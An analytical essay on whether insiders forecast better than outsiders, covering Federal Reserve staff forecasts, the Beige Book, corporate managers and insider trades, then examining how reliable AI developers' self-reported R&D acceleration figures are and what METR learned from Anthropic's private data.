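They also doubted that the staff were exploiting knowledge of future interest rates. Policy takes at least three or four quarters to have much effect, but the Fed's forecasts were already better one or two quarters ahead. If the staff had predicted high inflation because they knew that interest rates were about to fall, high staff forecasts should have come before rate cuts, but they tended to come before rate rises. That left better interpretation as the most likely source of the Fed's advantage, since the Fed spent far more on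 forecasting than any private firm.

Outsiders could infer a little of the Fed staff's private information from the Fed's interest rate decisions. When the Fed raised its target by one percentage point, the staff's inflation forecast was, on average, about a quarter of a point above private ones. Private forecasters raised their own by roughly 0.15 points, a little over half as much as the signal justified. But many of these estimates were only marginally significant, and some economists have since argued that private forecasters were responding to the same economic news as the Fed.

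### Did the advantage last?

American inflation became low and steady in the 1990s. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, added data up to 2001 and compared both sides with a naive forecast, which assumed that inflation would equal its average over the previous four quarters. Taking the square root of their average squared errors gives the typical error, in percentage points, for inflation a year ahead:

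| Forecast | 1974–1991 | 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.55 | 0.96 |
| Fed staff | 1.57 | 0.84 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.01 | 1.05 |

D'Agostino and Whelan concluded that the Fed had lost its advantage at this range. When they predicted inflation from both forecasts together, the weight on the Fed's forecast fell from 1.57 to 0.28, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

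The table suggests a smaller change. Private forecasters' typical error was 28% larger than the Fed's in the first period and 25% larger in the second. The gap halved in percentage points mainly because everyone's errors shrank. The two tests can give different results because the weights allow for consistent bias. If private forecasters always predicted inflation half a point too high, this would increase their error in the table but would not reduce their weight. The second period has only 40 quarters, so neither result is very secure.

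The Fed's record of forecasting output got worse. In 1992–2001, the squared errors of its year-ahead forecasts were 29% larger than those of a naive forecast that growth would equal its past average. Private forecasters' squared errors were 6% larger than the naive forecast's.

The staff kept their advantage in estimating current-quarter inflation. D'Agostino and Whelan credit the large team that follows small parts of the economy and tracks one-off events, such as changes in state sales taxes. (Whelan used to work on the Fed's price forecasting team.) For longer forecasts, they suggest that greater openness reduced the advantage. In February 1994, the Fed began to announce its interest rate decisions, and it later added statements about the economy. It had also persuaded people that it would keep inflation low, so outsiders no longer had to guess how much inflation it would tolerate.

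Less of the variation in inflation was also predictable by anyone. In a simple equation that predicts each quarter's inflation from the previous quarter's, the coefficient fell from 0.84 to 0.32. The share of the variation that the equation explains is roughly the square of this coefficient, so that share fell from about 71% to 10%.

Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2023), in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, extended the comparison with Blue Chip to 2016. Before 1994, the Fed's forecasts two quarters ahead had a weight of 1.11 and Blue Chip's had a weight of −0.28. Afterwards, the weights were 0.22 and 0.10. For inflation a year ahead, the best combination after 1994 was:

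inflation = 2.05 − 0.19 × Blue Chip forecast + 0.10 × Fed forecast

If both forecasts rose from 2% to 3%, this prediction would only fall from 1.87% to 1.78%. The Fed's and outsiders' forecasts had both become nearly useless for predicting when inflation would differ from about 2%, so outsiders hadn't really caught up with the Fed.

Guisinger and colleagues also disagree with Romer and Romer about the source of the earlier advantage. The Fed's staff base their forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates, which they may know better than outsiders do. To test this, the researchers used interest rate futures prices, which reflect the rates investors expect. For forecasts two or more quarters ahead, when the Fed had the path right and investors had it wrong, the data were consistent with Blue Chip adding nothing to the Fed's forecast. When both were right or both were wrong, the data were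 not consistent with this.

This difference may be largely due to the number of forecasts in each group. Only the Fed had the path right in 52 forecasts, while neither side had an advantage in 148, and a smaller sample makes any hypothesis harder to reject. Three quarters ahead, the weight on the Fed's forecast was 0.56 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. If knowing the path were decisive, the weight should have been clearly higher in the first group.

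Their estimate of how much the path matters seems more useful. Knowing the path accounted for 20% to 30% of the difference between the Fed's squared errors and the private sector's, so other factors would have to explain most of the difference.

A comparison within the Fed also suggests that control over policy was not the main source of the Fed's forecasting advantage. Committee members should know their own intentions better than the staff do, yet Christina Romer agreed in an interview with the Minneapolis Fed that the committee's forecasts added little to the staff's. She cautioned that the data were limited.

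### Conversations with businesses

The Beige Book is the Federal Reserve's summary of what business contacts across the country say about current conditions. The Fed has produced it since 1970 and now publishes it eight times a year, before its interest rate meetings. Like the Harvard service's contacts abroad, these contacts have an advantage mainly because they can describe what is happening around them before it appears in official figures.

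To test the Beige Book, economists have to turn its text into numbers. *Regional Economic Sentiment*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, describes how software can score how positive or negative the text is, for the country as a whole and for each of the Fed's 12 districts. The national and district scores tend to rise and fall with the economy, but the districts differ widely, and the national summary doesn't always match a simple combination of the district reports.

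*The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that the district reports were much better than the national summary at detecting current recessions and forecasting ones in the near future. A national summary can hide a decline that has started in one region.

The Boston study also tested whether the reports added anything to public financial indicators. The reports improved a model that forecast recessions over the next three months from share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. They didn't clearly improve a model that used the excess bond premium, which is the part of companies' extra borrowing costs that their expected defaults don't explain. Bond investors may already have known much of what the contacts said, or may have been reacting to the same problems.

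Other Federal Reserve economists have found that the text helps to estimate current GDP growth, even after accounting for recent growth.

Knowing whether the economy is in recession now is valuable because the NBER's committee often announces the start of a recession many months late. *Forecasting US Recessions in Real Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* therefore focuses on whether the economy was in recession last month, is in one now or will be in one next month. Its simulated forecasts start at the end of 1984 and use only what a forecaster would have known at each date. This is a much fairer test than fitting a model to the whole history, but the United States had only four recessions in the next four decades, so catching one more or one fewer would greatly change a method's measured accuracy.

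### Managers and outside analysts

Managers' inside knowledge of their company doesn't always make them better than outsiders at forecasting its profits. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Analysts were more accurate for companies whose earnings moved with economy-wide conditions such as GDP and energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on actions of their own that outsiders found hard to anticipate.

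An airline's managers, for example, know which routes they plan to cut, but they have no special knowledge of next year's fuel price. An analyst who follows several airlines and can ask an economist about oil may well forecast the fuel bill better than they can.

Such comparisons also depend on who publishes first, because an analyst who publishes after the manager can start from the manager's number. Earlier studies disagreed about whether managers or analysts were more accurate, and their results were closely related to the timing of the forecasts.

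Managers have a further advantage that economic forecasters mostly lack. They can influence analysts' forecasts by giving guidance, and reported earnings through their accounting choices (Bradshaw et al., 2010). A close match between forecast and result may therefore show that managers influenced both.

Suppose a company's business really earned $1.90 a share, but its managers expect to report $2.00 by making favourable accounting choices, and they tell analysts to expect that number. An analyst who repeats it will look perfectly accurate, while one who forecasts $1.92 will be wrong by eight cents, even though $1.92 is much closer to what the business earned.

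*Do Analysts Sacrifice Forecast Accuracy for Informativeness?* finds that analysts depart from guidance when they suspect that managers are manipulating earnings. Their forecasts are then less accurate at predicting reported earnings, but closer to what earnings would have been without manipulation. Scoring forecasts against a number that the insider controls can therefore reward people for repeating the insider's preferred figure.

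### Share trades by company insiders

Insiders who buy or sell shares risk their own money, so their trades may reflect what they believe more accurately than their guidance does. But they also trade for personal reasons, such as buying a house or diversifying their savings. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012), in *Decoding Inside Information*, separated these routine trades from the rest, which they call opportunistic. For instance, a director who sells some shares every April is probably following a habit, not reacting to news.

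The researchers classified traders by their past behaviour, so the classification didn't depend on what the share price did next. A portfolio that followed the opportunistic trades earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what the shares' general risks would explain) of 0.82% a month, or about 10% a year. Routine trades earned essentially no abnormal return.

Routine trades made up more than half of all insider trades, according to the working-paper version, so anyone following every trade would have mixed the useful signals with a larger number of useless ones. The opportunistic trades also predicted later news about the companies, which suggests the traders had specific information.

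The best-informed traders were local insiders without executive jobs, at poorly governed companies whose business was concentrated in one area. Opportunistic traders were also more likely to face enforcement action from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Executives may know just as much but be more careful about trading on it, because people watch them more closely.

Insiders' sales are a less reliable signal than their purchases. Researchers who re-examined the results for sales noted that the gap between opportunistic and routine ones seemed to come largely from shares rising after routine sales rather than falling after opportunistic ones. A director's sale is therefore weak evidence of bad news, even when it doesn't look routine.

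### When private knowledge helps

The Beige Book's value is clearest for forecasts up to about three months ahead, as one would expect if its advantage comes from earlier data. Better interpretation can help further ahead. In the Romers' data, the Fed's advantage on inflation was greater a year ahead than in the current quarter. *Revisiting the greenbook's relative forecasting performance* reports the same pattern in a longer sample, finding that the inflation advantage had shrunk but remained substantial and that there was no advantage for output. These results conflict with D'Agostino and Whelan's conclusion that only the short-range advantage survived, so the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that private knowledge is useful only in the short term.

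The evidence is more consistent about what insiders can forecast better than outsiders. Managers' forecasts and opportunistic trades both reflect private knowledge about a particular company, and managers lose their advantage when the wider economy drives profits. The Fed's staff have forecast a whole economy better than outsiders, but they had a large team, and their advantage was more reliable for inflation than for output. None of this evidence suggests that running one company helps someone forecast the economy.

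It is less clear whether insiders help more when conditions are changing. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared the Fed staff's forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters with Blue Chip's. Before the pandemic, private forecasts did about as well on average, but the staff kept an edge when inflation came in lower than expected, so an average over calm years can hide an advantage that appears only in unusual ones. Similarly, in the early 1980s the staff foresaw a fall in inflation that private forecasters missed.

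*Does the federal reserve staff still beat private forecasters?*, by Jung, El-Shagi and Giesen, also confirms that the staff forecast inflation better than private forecasters, and finds that they did relatively better when uncertainty was high. But the comparison was not robust to large shocks, including oil price shocks. That is plausible, since a large staff and advance knowledge of American interest rates give little warning of a sudden change in the price of oil.

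## How reliable are the figures that AI developers publish about themselves?

AI developers choose which internal figures to publish, how to define them and whether to update them. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, eventually releases its staff forecasts, including the inaccurate ones. Most of the figures that developers released in 2026 appear to be honest counts, but what the companies counted (merged code, hours of agent use, staff opinions) is only loosely related to capability.

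### Code, agents and computing power

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the amount of code each engineer merges per day has risen eightfold since 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Together, the two figures show that Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of speed. If each engineer produced eight times as much code as in 2024 and wrote exactly 20% of it by hand, that would be 1.6 times as much handwritten code as in 2024, on top of directing Claude and reviewing its work. That is hard to believe, so Claude's share was probably well above 80%. At a share of 90%, an engineer would be writing 0.8 times as much by hand as in 2024, and at 95%, 0.4 times as much. Like a score on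 a saturated benchmark, a share near 100% barely moves, even when the way people work changes a lot.

In September 2026, OpenAI described how its research staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. The agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. These figures measure effort, so eight hours an agent spends on a bad idea count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious bug.

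OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had far more computing power than in 2025, which would probably have raised the number anyway. I find the drop in requests for technical help more persuasive. Researchers had been posting fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows they hadn't moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody had an obvious reason to push these numbers down, so they are decent evidence that agents have taken over this kind of help.

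OpenAI's data can also show that a slowdown was smaller than it might have seemed. On 7 August, the company restricted where its staff could run its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%. A forecaster who had heard only about the restrictions might have expected a much bigger interruption.

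### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Anthropic says Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work and had not reached AL5 on any of it.

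An index that counts tasks above a threshold can jump even when the underlying progress is steady, so a rise from 1% to 26% in six months isn't necessarily a sudden leap in capability. Suppose the tasks are spread along a bell curve according to how far Claude can take them, and the whole curve moves steadily towards more automation. Raising the share of tasks above the AL4 line from 1% to 26% requires a shift of 1.7 standard deviations. The same shift would have raised the share from about 0.003% to 1% in the previous six months, a change too small to notice, and would raise it to 85% in the next six.

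A straight line through the same two figures reaches only 51% by February 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation may be right, but it depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which two figures can't determine.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. If a newer Claude model applies a looser standard than an older one for what counts as leading a task, the index will rise even when nothing else has changed. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. It could measure the effect by having people rate a random sample of tasks, or by having the same model rate both the February and August tasks.

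### Success rates on real research tasks

OpenAI went further than counting code or rating automation by estimating how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers had given them. An AI classifier sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and judged the results. OpenAI included only tasks whose outcomes it could determine, left out uncertain cases, and dropped points on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

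The September post covered January to July. In November, OpenAI published an update with a revised method and a longer series. Google had meanwhile published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covered only one period, so outsiders can't calculate a trend from it.

These success rates are probably the most useful of the published figures, because they come from work that somebody needed done. They are also the basis of a serious attack on benchmark-based forecasts. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues as follows:

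1. Find the length of task on which a company's agents succeed 80% of the time. This is about 9 minutes at Google. At OpenAI it is about 16 minutes, after Naam raises the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.
2. Estimate the 80% time horizon that benchmarks imply for the same companies' models. Naam uses a rule of thumb that every five points on the ECI doubles the horizon.
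3. Compare the two. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.
4. Compare the growth rates. Between June and October, the 80% task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

The growth rates matter most for Naam's conclusion. As he points out, even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, so a constant gap would just push the benchmark-based forecasts later.

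The benchmark side of his comparison is an extrapolation. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives 8.8 hours, a horizon that METR had not measured for any model when it last used its January task suite. But the extrapolation looks reasonable. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, and GPT-6 Astra is about six ECI points above it:

4 hours × 2^(6/5) = 9.2 hours

METR's newer tasks support the same conclusion. If Faisal's figure of a working week for recent models is a 50% horizon, METR's typical curve would put the 80% horizon at about eight hours. The mismatch must therefore come from differences between the tasks or in how people measured them, not from a bad guess about the benchmark.

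### How much of the gap is real?

Differences in who is timed could account for a large part of the gaps. METR times people who have the right skills but are new to the project, and Naam says an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the gaps could shrink to factors of 3.3 and 4.1. Ten is the upper end of Naam's range, though, so the remaining gaps are probably larger.

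Requests that no agent could fulfil also matter, and more than one might expect. Imagine a model with a 50% horizon of five hours and METR's typical curve, which gives it an 80% horizon of about an hour. Now suppose that 15% of the requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones:

0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94

It can do that only on much shorter tasks, so its 80% horizon falls from about 60 minutes to 12, while its 50% horizon falls much less, from 5 hours to 3.3. An 80% success rate is therefore a poor choice for comparing clean benchmark tasks with untidy real ones. Naam has tried to correct for this in OpenAI's figure and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He hasn't corrected Google's, so its nine minutes may partly reflect bad requests.

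Human help makes the gap look smaller than it is. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI still counted those tasks as successes, but agents in METR's tests get no help, so a strict comparison would exclude those tasks.

The hardest factor to assess is which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI says they increasingly give agents higher-level and longer work. This can hide progress even among tasks of the same length, as a made-up example shows:

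| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks: share of requests | 80% | 40% |
| Routine tasks: success rate | 60% | 80% |
| Difficult tasks: share of requests | 20% | 60% |
| Difficult tasks: success rate | 10% | 30% |
| Overall success rate | 50% | 50% |

The agent has improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task, but its overall success rate hasn't changed, because people now trust it with harder work. The success rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents, if researchers learn which tasks agents are bad at and stop giving them those tasks.

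So Naam is right that forecasters shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon of nine hours as nine hours of a researcher's real work. He acknowledges that METR and the AI 2027 forecasters had expected some gap, but the estimate he cites was a tenfold gap at most. Even after a generous allowance for expertise, the benchmark estimates are several times too long.

His claim about growth is weaker. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's typical curve, that rise implies:

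doublings = [ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.23/0.77)] / 0.6 = 1.75

That is 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which is roughly the rate METR and others have found on benchmarks. Naam gets a different answer because he looks at short tasks with an 80% success rate, over four months. Both results could be correct, because if most failures on short tasks come from unclear requests or broken tools, a better model will hardly change the task length at which the success rate is 80%, though it may do much better on long tasks.

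The 0.6 in my estimate comes from benchmark tasks and may not apply to real ones. If real success rates fall more gently as tasks get longer, the same improvement means more doublings. The changing mix of requests, however, could bias the estimate in either direction.

If real and benchmark task lengths both double every four months, a 33-fold gap between them means real work lags about 20 months behind the benchmarks, and a 3.3-fold gap means a lag of about seven months. If real task lengths grow more slowly, the lag will keep increasing. Another year of OpenAI's series, with the same method throughout, should make it fairly clear whether real task lengths are growing more slowly.

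### A measure that doesn't use tasks

OpenAI took a different approach in another November release. Mowshowitz reports that the company showed how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed it as a way to monitor the pace of AI development. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are:

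perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely options.

This measure has two advantages over a benchmark. It averages over a very large number of predictions, so researchers can measure small improvements precisely, and nobody has to write harder tasks every year. But comparisons are valid only if the models predict the same text, divided into fragments in the same way, and that text wasn't in their training data.

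Perplexity also does not reflect gains from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. This would be a serious weakness in an official measure of the pace of AI progress, because a developer under pressure to slow down could shift spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its perplexity would then stop improving while its models kept getting more capable.

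### Asking the staff

Some of the largest figures come from asking researchers how much AI helps them. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that people voted by clicking on emojis and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

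There is good reason to be wary of these figures. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's agents are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant, because people are still comparing what they did with a guess about what they would have done without AI.

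Even if 12 were accurate, it wouldn't mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work that limits progress by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

Progress is 1.8 times as fast if p is 50%, and 3.8 times as fast if p is 80%. METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly a doubling of the pace, which requires p to be about 55%. So the two numbers are consistent. A researcher may set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day but still have to wait a week for a training run.

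Staff surveys have also been used to support claims that AI was not speeding up research very much. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR concluded that the survey was little help in judging the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and answer options that were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

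One miscounted answer matters more in a small survey, and even without errors, a small survey is weak evidence that nobody on staff would say yes. If 15 people answer and none says yes, up to about 18% of all staff might still have said yes if asked. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. A forecaster who checked only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right would therefore have learned nothing about how reliable its survey was.

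### The public and private versions of one report

The clearest comparison between a public statement and private evidence concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), the company plans to have taken specific steps by the time it reaches that threshold to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

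METR read both the public report and a longer private version. Brinsa says that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

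The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Suppose the estimate was 1.97, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.6. No published method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but hardly enough to justify an unqualified "not yet".

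METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of its findings, went further and said the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

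Later statements were also less precise than the private estimate. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Readers who combined this with the August statement could conclude that the true figure was probably between 1.5 and 2. Anthropic's private central estimate was near the top of that range and would have been much more useful for forecasting than the two limits.

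The correction took almost three months. By the time METR published its review on 5 November, Anthropic had trained two more models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if a developer can suppress reviews, readers can't know whether the published ones are typical. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had better terms in one respect. Anthropic could redact non-public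 information, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

In a statement that ETV Bharat carried on 6 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside the company and on where it stood against its safety policy. The report does not seem to have appeared by late November.

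### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

Developers have reasons to publish both high and low figures. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors may pay more for a company whose models help to build better models. High figures also help with recruitment and support warnings about rapid progress, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued in September.

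Low figures help a company stay below the thresholds in its own safety policy. Anthropic writes that policy, judges its own compliance, and can revise it. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" deserves the same scrutiny that investors give to profits that barely meet a target.

OpenAI had the opposite incentive, to overstate its progress. In 2025 it announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it said that it had reached the goal according to its own measurements. OpenAI had chosen the goal, the definition and the date. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its own data on interventions suggest that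 the system relied heavily on that human direction.

The effect of regulation is harder to predict. A developer that fears strict rules may want its models to seem less dangerous, while one that expects to cope with strict rules better than its rivals may want them to seem more dangerous. Anthropic has also tried to influence the rules directly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses the company's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden much state law.

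Competition mostly affects what companies leave out. McCandlish may well be right that the redacted details would help rivals. If so, companies are least willing to publish the most informative evidence about the pace of research. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and praises OpenAI for setting a standard that Google seems to be following.

Forecasters do better to consider what the publisher wanted from each document than to adjust every self-reported figure downwards, because the incentives conflict. Findings that work against the publisher's aim are more credible, such as a risk report's finding that a model is close to a threshold or a progress announcement's admission that people still have to help. OpenAI's admission that most of its successful long tasks needed intervention is therefore more credible than its claim to have reached its goal. Similarly, Anthropic's private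 remark that it might already exceed 2 is more credible than its public denial.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Very little of this information is compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all make large developers disclose something about their most powerful models, but they concentrate on safety procedures and incidents:

| Law | What developers must publish | What they must send to the authorities |
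|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, which they must review every year, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, on lines similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
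| EU AI Act | A summary of the content they used for training | Notice within two weeks that a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk; technical documentation on request; serious incidents |

Under the state laws, this information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. In Europe, it goes to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers who have signed a voluntary European code of practice also send the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks by the time they release the model. They then generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

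None of these laws requires a developer to publish its models' success rates on internal research tasks, scores for unreleased models or an estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing those secrets.

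California's quarterly summaries come closest to what a forecaster would want, because they cover models that a company is using internally and may not have released. But the state exempts them from its public records law, so outsiders can't read them.

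## What did an outside evaluator learn from a developer's private data?

To assess Anthropic, METR used the kind of information that no law requires a developer to publish. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much AI had contributed to any speed-up, and whether anything was likely to slow progress down. METR explained that extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly sped up AI development.

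### What METR could see

According to METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR received scores for unreleased models, historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, the amount of computing power used for different kinds of training, and forecasts of a future model's results. It also received headcounts, records crediting advances to particular staff members, counts of code changes, figures for spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI systems had done on their own.

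METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, which were agreed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic provided most of what METR asked for but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data for it, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believes nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring acceleration. Their help made the assessment much better informed, but it also made METR depend on Anthropic for the records it was interpreting. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but no outside party can confirm an internal test score. METR did see sample tasks from the internal benchmarks, which gave it some idea of what the scores meant.

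### Calculating an acceleration

METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same statistical method as the public index but different data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these data with Epoch's public dataset, but the two overlap so little that AECI and public ECI scores are not directly comparable.

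To look for an acceleration, the analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date:

score before the break = s + b₁(t − T)

score after the break = s + b₂(t − T)

acceleration = b₂ / b₁

Here T is the date of the break, s is the score on that date, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates of progress before and after it. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of a point, so one can compare accelerations on two indices even when they use different scales.

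For example, suppose an imaginary developer's best model scored 130 in March 2024 and 149 in October 2025. That is 19 points in 19 months, or 12 points a year. If its best model scored 172 in October 2026, it gained 23 points in the next year, and its acceleration was 23/12, or 1.9. (A real analysis fits the lines through all the models instead of joining the end points.)

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the developer's true earlier rate was 15 points a year, the acceleration is 1.5, but if it was 9, the acceleration is 2.6. Overestimating the earlier rate therefore distorts the acceleration more than underestimating it by the same amount, which may help explain why METR's confidence interval extends further above its estimate than below it.

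The analyst also has to choose the date of the break. Choosing October 2025 because the scores seem to turn upwards there makes a chance run of strong models look like a change of pace. In simulations, Ho and colleagues often found accelerations when progress was actually steady, which is a reason to be careful about choosing the date this way.

Another choice is which models to include. In its public analysis, Epoch AI tried four ways of selecting the data and eight curves. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third carried the best score forward from day to day, and the fourth drew a sloping line between successive records, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions were the same under all four.

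The measured acceleration also depends on how the analyst dates unreleased models. Suppose the imaginary developer usually releases a model three months after training it. If the analyst dates old models by release and the newest by the end of training, the newest model appears three months too early. Its 23-point gain took 15 months rather than the apparent 12, so the acceleration was 1.5 instead of 1.9.

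### What METR concluded

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also includes uncertainties that a fitted line can't capture, such as whether the index measures the right things. Most METR staff on the project came to share this view, though some disagreements remained.

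METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power had been growing for years, and steady growth helps to explain why models keep improving but not why they began to improve faster.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI mainly helped people do research, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

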